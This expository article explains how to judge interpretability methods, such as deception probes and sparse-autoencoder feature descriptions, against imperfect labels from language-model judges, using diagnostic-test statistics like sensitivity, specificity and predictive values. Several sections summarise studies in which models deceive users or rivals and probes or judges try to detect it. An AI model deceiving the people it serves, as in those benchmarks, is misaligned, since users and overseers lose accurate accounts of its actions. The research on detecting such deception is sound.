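# Judging interpretability methods against labels made by imperfect models

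## The method, the reference and the truth

Interpretability research tries to find out what information about a text an AI model's internal numbers contain, and how those numbers lead to the model's output. Researchers have to check a new method against some reference, very often a set of labels from another language model, and those labels contain mistakes. Doctors have had the same problem for much longer, since they often have to judge a new diagnostic test by an older test that also makes mistakes. Medical statisticians have developed terms for the problem and several partial solutions.

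Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts of its model answering users and wants to know in which ones the model deceived the user. Its researchers have built a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags some answers as deceptive. To test the detector, they need to know which answers really were deceptive, but nobody wants to read all the transcripts. So they give them to a second language model, with written instructions on what counts as deception, and it labels each one "deceptive" or "honest". Then they count how often the flags match the labels.

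Every transcript has a true status: the answer was deceptive or it was not (assuming, for now, that people agree on what "deceptive" means). The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls the property that a test looks for the *target condition*. The second model's labels are distinct from the true status, and diagnostic research calls the source of such labels the *reference standard*. The detector is the *index test*, the term that *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) uses for the new test under evaluation.

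The researchers end up with a table of 10,000 rows and two columns, flag and label, with no column for the true status. They can't tell from the table which of the two is wrong when they differ, or whether both are wrong when they match. The FDA illustrates this with an invented study of 220 patients whose true condition is given. The new test and the older one agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong about 7 of them. Without the true condition, a reader couldn't distinguish those 7 from the patients both tests got right.

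### Probes, features and judges

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes those activations as input and predicts whether some property is present. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the activations. This sum is the probe's score, and the probe flags the property when the score passes a threshold. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), for instance, fits a separate logistic regression to each layer, using the activations at the last position of the prompt. Probes also make mistakes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear deception probes pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on harmless responses.

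A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations, or sometimes a single unit, that is active on some inputs and that researchers describe in words, such as "coffee". According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a model probably encodes more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It learns to reproduce the activations through a much wider middle layer, in which only a few units are active at a time. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, call the resulting features "potentially interpretable". The word "potentially" is needed because somebody still has to find out what each feature responds to and check that the description is right.

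A *judge* is a language model that assigns labels or verdicts in an evaluation. Researchers use judges mainly because free text is hard to grade any other way. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, collects 5,040 responses from seven models and gives this reason for using a judge to label them.

The 10,000 transcripts are hypothetical, but Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same evaluation in *AgentDecept*. They had nine models do everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, often under pressure that made an honest report awkward. A judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared what each model told the user with the log of what it had done. It voted three times on each transcript, and a label stood if at least two votes agreed. The researchers then trained probes on these labels and scored the probes against the same judge's labels.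 Doubtful verdicts were marked for human review, but the researchers point out that such a mark is not the same as a completed human label.

A rule can sometimes replace the judge. In its lie-detection experiments, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This makes the label much more reliable, but it limits the experiments to lies that the model was instructed to tell.

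### Counting the errors

Suppose now that someone does know the truth about the 10,000 transcripts, and that 1,000 of them are deceptive. The probe's results against the truth are these:

| | Truly deceptive | Truly honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags it | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Probe does not flag it | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that test positive, here 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that test negative, here 8,550 out of 9,000, or 0.95. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 10%.

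A third of the flags are wrong (450 of 1,350), even though the two rates sound good, because honest transcripts are so much more common that even a 5% error rate on them produces many false alarms. Overall accuracy can mislead too. The probe is right on 94.5% of the transcripts, but calling every transcript honest would be right on 90%.

*Youden's J*, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, avoids that trap. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus one:

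J = 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85

A perfect test has a J of 1. A test that calls everything honest has sensitivity 0 and specificity 1, so its J is 0. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, call a test with a J below 0 misleading because its results are negatively associated with the true diagnosis.

The judge in the example has the same sensitivity and specificity as the probe. It also correctly labels 900 of the deceptive answers and mislabels 450 honest ones as deceptive, though these may not be the same transcripts that the probe flags. It therefore labels 1,350 transcripts deceptive when only 1,000 are.

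Published results suggest that the example is realistic. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests language models on questions about statutes, compares a judge's grades with human ones. The human raters called 72.0% of the answers correct. The judge and the humans both accepted 61.2% of all answers and both rejected 27.1%. If the humans were right and "correct" counts as the positive result, the judge's sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity 0.97. Other judges often do worse. Across 13 healthcare studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) examined, judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The judge in the example matches the truth on 94.5% of transcripts, so if anything the example overstates how accurate judges are. Its prevalence is also realistic. Across the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested, their judge called 424 of 4,080 decided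 transcripts deceptive, or 10.4%.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the probe catch more deception but also raise more false alarms. Researchers who want a figure that doesn't depend on the threshold usually report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. For a test that outputs only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the flags in the example would have an AUROC of 0.925.

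A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positives when few false alarms are allowed. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect outright false claims and tested it on 37 transcripts that the judge had labelled positive and 295 that it had labelled negative. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, which means it scored the positive transcript higher in about 10,700 of the 10,915 possible positive-negative pairs. But at a threshold that produced false alarms on 1% of neutral turns in the conversations, it caught only 7 of the 37 positives. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

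An AUROC far below 0.5 can reveal a problem with the data used to fit a probe. Jayabahu set up a game in which a model sees a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. For a model that had learned to deceive rivals every time, a probe fitted on ally conversations to read out the true bit scored 0.006 on rival conversations, ranking almost every pair backwards. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are opposites with a rival but always the same with an ally, so ally conversations cannot show which of the two the probe picks up. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. Fitting on ally conversations alone had left the probe's target ambiguous, and Jayabahu could see this only because the game supplies the true bit.

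### Unrelated errors and ordinary agreement

The error rates don't show whether the probe and the judge make errors on the same transcripts. Each misses 100 deceptive answers, which could be the same 100 or two sets with no overlap.

The usual starting assumption is *conditional independence*. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, define it in words: once the true status of a case is known, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other. For the deceptive transcripts this means

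P(probe + and judge + | deceptive) = P(probe + | deceptive) × P(judge + | deceptive) = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

where the vertical bar means "given that the transcript is". The same multiplication has to hold for the honest transcripts. If it does, the probe and the judge both catch about 810 of the 1,000 deceptive answers and both miss about 10. They both wrongly flag 22 or 23 of the 9,000 honest ones. Someone who learns that the judge missed a particular deceptive answer has learned nothing about the probe, whose chance of missing it is still 10%.

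Under conditional independence, the probe's flags and the judge's labels are still related. The two agree on about 8,965 of the 10,000 transcripts, and both mark about 832 as positive. If each had assigned its 1,350 positives at random, they would have shared about 182. The whole excess arises because both track the truth. Two good tests agree a lot even when their errors are unrelated, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence about whether they share errors.

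The FDA's invented patients show the other situation, *shared errors* or conditional dependence, in which tests err together more often than chance would produce among cases with the same true status. Of the 51 patients who have the condition, the new test misses 7 and the older test misses 11. If the misses were unrelated, we would expect both tests to miss one or two of the same patients (7 × 11 / 51 is about 1.5), but they both miss 6. One cannot detect these shared errors from the tests' overall agreement, which is 95.9%.

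So assuming conditional independence requires a justification based on how the tests work. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts the assumption only for tests that rest on different biology, such as inspecting an organ by eye and detecting a microbe's genetic material with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR).

### Medicine and the gold standard

Medicine faced these problems first, for practical reasons. Doctors often can't observe a disease directly, and the surest way to confirm it may be expensive or invasive, or the patient may refuse it. Keddie and colleagues note that there is no perfect test for tuberculosis, schistosomiasis or influenza. Yet people keep developing new tests, and somebody has to decide whether to trust them. The bibliography of the FDA guidance goes back to a 1954 paper on misclassification in two-by-two tables.

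A typical case arose when laboratories that had relied on culture (growing the microbe from a sample) began using PCR. When PCR is judged against culture, an infection that only PCR finds counts as a false positive. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) observes that culture may have missed a real infection.

The term for the trusted comparison, "gold standard", can mislead because it sounds like a guarantee. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues do reserve it for a test with 100% sensitivity and specificity, but in ordinary medical use it has come to mean something weaker. In *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014) describe it as only the best test available under reasonable conditions, and they expect past gold standards to have been replaced by now.

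The FDA tries to mark the difference by using different terms. It allows "sensitivity" and "specificity" only for comparisons with a reference standard, which it defines as the best available method for establishing the condition. For a comparison with anything less, it asks for "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", although the arithmetic is identical. Another common practice is to report *apparent* sensitivity and specificity, which are computed as if the reference standard were always right. The probe in the example has a true sensitivity of 0.90. Its apparent sensitivity is the share it flags of the 1,350 transcripts that the judge labeled "deceptive". Since 450 of those transcripts are honest, there is no reason to expect that share to be 0.90 as well.

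## Where a fallible model enters an interpretability evaluation

In the transcript example, all of the judge's mistakes are in the labels. Interpretability researchers also use models to write the description that counts as the correct answer, or to predict from a description when a feature will be active. Mistakes have different consequences in each of these three roles, and only labelling closely resembles the doctor's problem with an imperfect older test.

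### Labels on inputs

The deception probes of Zhang and colleagues illustrate the labelling role, since a judge's labels determined which of the probes' flags counted as right. Researchers evaluate features in the same way. Suppose a feature has the description "cooking recipes", and we want to check that its strong activations occur on recipes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measures this with *purity*. A model reads ordinary text samples and labels each one 0, 1 or 2 for the concept. The researchers then rank the samples by how active the feature is on them and compute the average precision. At each positive sample in the ranking, they calculate the share of samples up to that point that are positive, and they average these shares. A feature scores 1 if every positive sample ranks above all the others.

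Here, the feature's activation is the index test, the model's label is the reference standard, and the target condition is that the text contains a recipe. If the model fails to label a recipe on which the feature is strongly active, purity falls even though the feature correctly activated.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a benchmark run on more than 200 sparse autoencoders, starts from labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, such as sentiment. It finds the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then fits a probe on that feature alone. High probe accuracy suggests that the autoencoder has isolated the concept. Wrong labels would distort that accuracy whether a person or a model had assigned them.

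### Descriptions as the correct answer

Researchers who train a model to describe features need reference descriptions to compare its output with, and they often use existing ones. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several language models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. Each of these *explainer* models receives a feature's direction in place of an ordinary word of its input and outputs a description. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features with descriptions that other language models wrote from texts that activate each feature. Li and colleagues kept 1,550 features out of training and, for these, treated the Neuronpedia description as the correct answer, which they call the "gold" description.

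GPT-4.1-mini was prompted to judge whether the explainer's description is accurate about when the feature activates, but it received only the two descriptions and no text on which the feature was active. The researchers converted its rating, from 1 to 5, to a score between 0 and 1. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to explain its own features, averaged 0.762.

The reported agreement between this judge and a human is 81.25%, which includes partial credit for near misses. One annotator looked at 100 pairs of outputs, each pair next to its gold description, and said which output was better or that they were equally good. The judge's scores implied the same answer for 64 pairs and the opposite preference for only 3, so the judge seems to compare texts reasonably well. But this check did not test the gold descriptions, which turned out to be the larger problem.

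Li and colleagues examined 100 outputs that the judge had scored 0. In 43.5% of the cases, they blamed the gold description, which was ambiguous or wrong about the texts that activate the feature. In 11%, the judge had rejected an output over a slight difference in wording. Plain mistakes by the explainer made up about 27%. The other 18% involved features that are active less than 0.001% of the time, which leaves too few examples to describe them. The paper presents only the 27% as genuine errors, yet it also classes the rare features as explainer errors. If they are included, the explainer was at fault in about 45% of the cases, and the gold description or the judge in slightly more than half.

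In one of these cases, the feature is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but the gold description refers to technical terms from computing. The explainer correctly wrote that the feature picks out comparisons and contrasts, and it scored 0.

Li and colleagues also scored the descriptions without the gold text. They had another model, a simulator, predict from a description how active the feature would be on each word of a text, and correlated the predictions with the real activations. The two ways of scoring don't give the same order (both are scaled to 100):

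| Source of the description | Judge's score | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Description copied from the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia "gold" description | 100 | 43.3 |

The fine-tuned model scores 1.8 points higher than the descriptions it learned from, and 2.3 points higher with a training method that takes less compute. These leads are small given standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 on each score, but no lead was possible under the judge. In the two rows above the gold descriptions in the table, copying a neighbour's description scores far better than the untrained model under the judge but slightly worse under the simulator. Copied descriptions also come from Neuronpedia, so they will tend to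 resemble the gold text in style and vocabulary. This may explain their higher scores under the judge, though Li and colleagues did not test it.

The simulator isn't entirely independent of the gold descriptions, because its training also used Neuronpedia labels. If anything, this should help the gold descriptions, which makes the explainers' lead a little more convincing.

### Why a better method loses marks

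Suppose the reference description is right for 800 of 1,000 features and a new explainer is right for 900. Suppose also that the explainer is equally accurate whether the reference is right or wrong.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer right | 720 | 180 |
| Explainer wrong | 80 | 20 |

A judge that compares the two texts perfectly finds a match in the 720 cases where both are right. It counts the other 280 as errors. (Two wrong descriptions of the same feature could match, but there are many ways to be wrong, so I in the table's last 20 cases counts as a mismatch.)

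The 280 errors therefore include the 20 cases in which both are wrong. In another 180, the explainer is right but is marked wrong because the reference is wrong. Its measured accuracy is 72%, and even an explainer that was always right could not score above 80%. A program that copied the reference, mistakes included, would score 100%.

As a method becomes more accurate, a larger share of its apparent errors is due to errors in the reference. For the explainer in the table, the reference accounts for 180 of the 280 mismatches. By the same reasoning, an explainer that is right on only half of the features would have 600 mismatches, 100 of them due to the reference. The same ceiling exists when the reference is an explanation published by human researchers, as in some tests of interpretability agents.

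Li and colleagues conclude that automated metrics may underestimate their explainer. That is plausible, but they examined only outputs with a score of 0. An explainer trained on Neuronpedia's descriptions may also have learned some of their mistakes, and when its output shares a mistake with the gold description, the judge gives it full marks. They did not check the high-scoring outputs for such cases, so the size of the net error is unknown.

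### Descriptions that hold only for some texts

A reference description can also be right about the texts its author saw and wrong about others. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one script into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

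The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked. Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia label described a topic or meaning. Such a label implies that the feature will be active on every version of the sentence. A *miss* is a version on which the feature is inactive.

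At layer 53, the deepest layer with available labels, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. At layer 16 the differences were much smaller, with miss rates between 14.8% and 21.3%. A feature at layer 40 labeled "Olympic athletes", for example, was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one.

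Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian somewhat. This selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. Poor labelling by a single model is also unlikely to explain the gaps, because labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave the same pattern, and a manual check found the labels largely accurate for the examples that activate each feature most.

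Whether a description is correct depends on which texts it is applied to. If an explainer wrote "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic", its description would be more accurate than Neuronpedia's label, but a judge that saw only the two descriptions would have no reason to prefer it.

### Who checks the descriptions

There are usually far too many features for people to examine them all. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface in which an expert sorts some features by hand and a classifier extends the expert's decisions to the rest. Three experts used it on 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. According to the resulting labels, between 45% and 51% of the features had adequate descriptions. Another 43% to 46% fell under "noisy activation", where the texts that activate the feature have no coherent pattern. Such a feature has no correct description, so any gold answer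 for it is arbitrary.

These percentages are uncertain because Kim and colleagues had to decide whether the experts were right. They assembled a reference set of 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors labelled each feature separately, and the author read the model's written reasons before choosing the final label. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the set reflects this author's reading of the categories "rather than independent ground truth".

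The experts' hand-assigned labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 against the reference set, while the classifier's extensions reached only 0.23 to 0.29. (F1 combines the share of a category's members that someone finds with the share of their assignments to it that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones.) Some of the gap between 0.65 and 1 may come from the author's or the model's errors, and the experts also agreed only moderately with one another (Cohen's kappa was between 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the gap should not be read as the experts' error rate.

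Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by automated scores alone. This put 58% of the features labeled noisy in the reference set into the "well-explained" category. The model that produces such scores has the third role, *scorer*.

### Predicting activations from a description

Researchers can score a description of a feature without a gold description to compare it with. If the description is good, a reader who has never seen the feature should be able to use it to predict where the feature will be active, and researchers can check the predictions by running the model. This test has three common versions.

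In *simulation*, the scorer receives the description and a text and predicts a number for every token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a feature has the description "coffee", and its real activations on the five words of "She drank coffee at noon" are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0. The scorer predicts 0, 2, 9, 0, 0. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists,

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

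where a stands for the real activations, p for the predicted ones, and a bar for an average. For this sentence r is 54.4 / √(51.2 × 60.8), or about 0.975. In practice researchers pool the tokens of many texts before computing r. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means no linear relation.

*Detection* is a simpler task. The scorer reads the description and a set of passages, some of which activate the feature, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. SAEBench's automated interpretability score uses detection. A model writes a description from examples that activate the feature to different degrees, then uses that description to predict which sequences in a new set activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

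*Fuzzing* tests whether the description is right about individual tokens. The scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. The feature is active on the marked tokens in the positive passages but not in the negative ones.

For detection and fuzzing, many researchers report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the scorer's sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, where J is Youden's J, so guessing gives 0.5. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs have 20 positive passages and 5 negative ones, so a scorer that always answered yes would get 80% plain accuracy.

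All three tests use computed activations as the reference, so the reference doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the computation has to be set up correctly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed activations for short passages and at first left out the special token that marks the beginning of a text. For the typical feature, the correlation with the activations on Neuronpedia was 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it.

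The fallible part is the scorer, which applies the description to produce a score. A low score may mean that the description is bad, that the feature has no pattern to describe, or that the scorer failed to apply a good description.

An evaluation can avoid relying on a scorer's predictions by running new texts through the model under study. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write prompts that should activate a feature if its description is right, and others on related subjects that should not. The score combines the share of the first kind that activate the feature with the share of the second kind that don't. Descriptions from their agent scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. The language model can still introduce error by writing a bad prompt, which counts against the description even if the description is correct.

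Liu and colleagues also describe what a feature does to the model's output, and they went back to using a model to judge these descriptions. A second model agreed with the first on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about the descriptions, and on 80.4% of decisions about whether a description correctly linked a feature's inputs to its outputs. Two researchers also checked these links for a sample of 40 features, and agreed with the judge on 95.0% and 92.5% of them. The human comparison is more informative, since two models may make the same mistakes.

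### How much the scores depend on the set-up

Many papers that propose a new kind of sparse autoencoder use these scores to argue that its features are easier to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues asked how much of the variation in scores comes from the autoencoder and how much from incidental choices in the evaluation. They took features from the models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions, while keeping their meaning the same.

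Their measure of reliability is the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If each feature kept the same score whatever the set-up, the ICC would be 1. Van der Ben and colleagues regard values below 0.50 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no stable difference to detect. In each cell below, the value for Pythia comes first and the value for Apertus second:

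| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Random draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Describing model | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

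Simulation and detection scores change little when a description is merely reworded, which suggests that the scorer responds to its meaning. Paraphrasing is enough to reorder fuzzing scores, however. Scores are even less stable across random draws of examples. A feature's simulation score on one draw barely predicts its score on another draw from the same corpus, and the ten best features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best on the next.

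A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really follow its description on encyclopedia articles but not on computer code, much as Karne's features did in some languages but not others. But specialisation is unlikely to explain why the top ten also differed between the Pile and C4, since both are collections of general web text.

The autoencoder's design explained little by comparison. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share anywhere was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. Van der Ben and colleagues' headline claim compares the sum of all four incidental sources with the design alone, which is rather generous to the claim, but in both of these cases a single source outweighed the design.

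Averages over many features vary less than scores for individual features. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora. Comparing two autoencoders by their averages is therefore more reliable than picking out the ten most interpretable features, although the differences between designs were also small, and which design scored higher depended on the measure. The experiments used the same scorer throughout, so the results don't include any variation that changing the scorer would add.

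### High scores without the description

Even a perfectly stable score can depend little on the description. Chen looked for rules that could pass these tests using only how the test items were built, and found a very simple one for fuzzing.

The rule works because Neuronpedia's software marks positive and negative passages differently. In a positive passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In a negative passage, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in the average positive passage, rounded up. More tokens are active at all than reach the 30% threshold, so negative passages get more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. In one stored run, every positive passage has one mark and every negative passage has two, so counting the marks gives all 25 answers correctly.

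Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored runs covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Under this rule, the answer is yes whenever the number of marks differs from the number the software gives to negative passages. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, the language models that originally scored these runs, reached 0.838 using the description.

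The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the rule uses the number of marks on negative passages, which the models did not have. A fairer rule needs only the passage itself and answers yes if the marked tokens form one unbroken stretch. On 500 further features that Chen had set aside, this rule scored 0.913 and the models scored 0.844. But on a small set of 27 runs from a Gemma model, the rule scored only 0.730, below the models' 0.794.

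Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. The same code reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs he checked, which is good evidence that the marks are right too.

Simulation data have similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia cuts its example passages around the most strongly activating token, which is the middle token in 91.3% of the passages that activate the feature. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732. In the data OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL neurons, the five most strongly activating sequences always come first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions reached 0.160. GPT-4 never saw the order of the file, so it can't have used this shortcut, but the comparison suggests that 0.160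 is a low correlation.

Chen gives a limit for what any rule based on the marks alone can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + D)

D is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on positive and negative passages. It is 0 if every pattern of marks is equally common in both groups and 1 if the groups share no pattern. In the run where positive passages had one mark and negative passages had two, D is 1, so the limit is a perfect score. If the software drew the marks for both groups from the same distribution, D would be 0 and no such rule could beat guessing.

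Chen tested whether the models had been using the marks by rebuilding the items so that the marks no longer indicated the answer. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, so the model had evidently not relied on the marks. Its original score was still poor evidence about the descriptions, because nobody could have ruled out that reliance without the rebuilt items.

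Chen does not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. He could test only one pair of autoencoders with a published difference in fuzzing scores, and removing the cues left that difference almost unchanged. He also used scores from Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to compare how 49 features rank on Neuronpedia's passages and on ordinary text cut at random points. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.732, and a test planned in advance did not show that the cues had reordered the features. But the test was weak. When Chen planted a cue for half of the features, the test did not detect it in any of 200 attempts.

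### What each case needs

The terms of diagnostic testing apply directly when a judge labels inputs, as in the transcript example. People can read a sample of the texts to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the statistical corrections require. If the labels have three levels, as in purity, people first have to choose which levels count as positive.

A gold description can't serve directly as the reference for a diagnostic test, because it is not a yes-or-no answer and two wrong descriptions usually disagree. Researchers can instead ask whether each description is true of its feature, and have people answer from texts on which the feature is and isn't active. The judge's verdict then has a sensitivity and a specificity. The human check by Li and colleagues can't supply these figures, because the annotator ranked outputs against gold descriptions that might have been wrong.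 It is often simpler to stop using the gold description as the standard and test both descriptions against the activations, as Li and colleagues did with the simulator.

When the model is a scorer, the reference is already right, so there are no wrong labels to correct. The scorer is part of the index test, so the evaluation needs to measure how much of the score depends on the description. Chen proposes two conditions. The scorer has to beat the best rule that ignores the description, on the same items, and it must no longer do so when given the description of a different feature. On ordinary text cut at random points, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the best fixed position for the peak gave 0.015. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several random draws, which gives an idea of whether a difference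 between two such scores would hold on a new set of examples.

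## How unrelated errors distort a measured accuracy

In the transcript example, the judge labels 1,350 answers deceptive, but 450 of them are honest. Suppose the judge's errors are unrelated to the probe's, so that the probe flags 90% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the honest ones whatever label the judge gave them. We can then calculate how the probe will score against the judge's labels.

The probe flags 810 of the 900 deceptive answers that the judge labelled correctly, and 22.5 of the 450 honest answers that the judge mislabelled as deceptive. (The counts can be fractional because they are averages over many repetitions of the study.) Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 832.5 out of 1,350, or 0.617, although its true sensitivity is 0.90. Of the 517.5 answers counted as misses, only 90 are deceptive, and the other 427.5 are honest answers that the probe correctly left unflagged.

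The apparent specificity hardly changes. The judge labels 8,650 answers honest, and only 100 of them are deceptive. The probe leaves 8,132.5 of the 8,650 unflagged, which gives 0.940 instead of 0.95. The researchers see this table:

| | Judge: deceptive | Judge: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags it | 832.5 | 517.5 | 1,350 |
| Probe does not flag it | 517.5 | 8,132.5 | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

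The general formulas need two more quantities. The judge's *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of its positive labels that are right, here 900 out of 1,350, or 0.667. Its *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of its negative labels that are right, here 8,550 out of 8,650, or 0.988. Then

apparent sensitivity = PPV × sensitivity + (1 − PPV) × (1 − specificity)

apparent specificity = NPV × specificity + (1 − NPV) × (1 − sensitivity)

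where the sensitivity and specificity on the right are the probe's true ones. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the same relations in terms of patient counts. The apparent sensitivity is a weighted average of how often the probe flags deceptive answers and how often it flags honest ones. Any probe that flags deceptive answers more often than honest ones will therefore look less sensitive than it is, unless all of the judge's positive labels are right.

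A probe can also gain apparent sensitivity by raising more false alarms. Against this judge, a worse probe with a true sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80 has an apparent sensitivity of 0.653, higher than the better probe's 0.617. This is because it flags a fifth of all honest answers, including a fifth of the 450 that the judge mislabelled.

### Why rare behaviours suffer most

The judge's false alarms come from honest transcripts and its correct positive labels come from deceptive ones, so its PPV depends on how many there are of each. If we keep the error rates of the probe and the judge fixed and change only the prevalence, we get:

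| Truly deceptive | Judge's PPV | Judge's NPV | Probe's apparent sensitivity | Probe's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.154 | 0.999 | 0.181 | 0.949 |
| 10% | 0.667 | 0.988 | 0.617 | 0.940 |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.905 | 0.855 | 0.869 |
| 90% | 0.994 | 0.514 | 0.895 | 0.536 |

When 1% of answers are deceptive, the judge correctly labels 90 answers as deceptive but also gives that label to 495 honest ones. Most of the answers labeled deceptive are therefore honest, so a probe that catches nine in ten deceptive answers appears to catch fewer than two in ten when measured against these labels.

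The same probe can therefore appear to perform very differently on two datasets. A team that tests it on equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers would report a sensitivity of about 0.86. Another team running it on ordinary traffic in which 1% of answers are deceptive would report 0.18. Readers might well conclude that the probe does not generalise, even though neither the probe nor the judge has changed.

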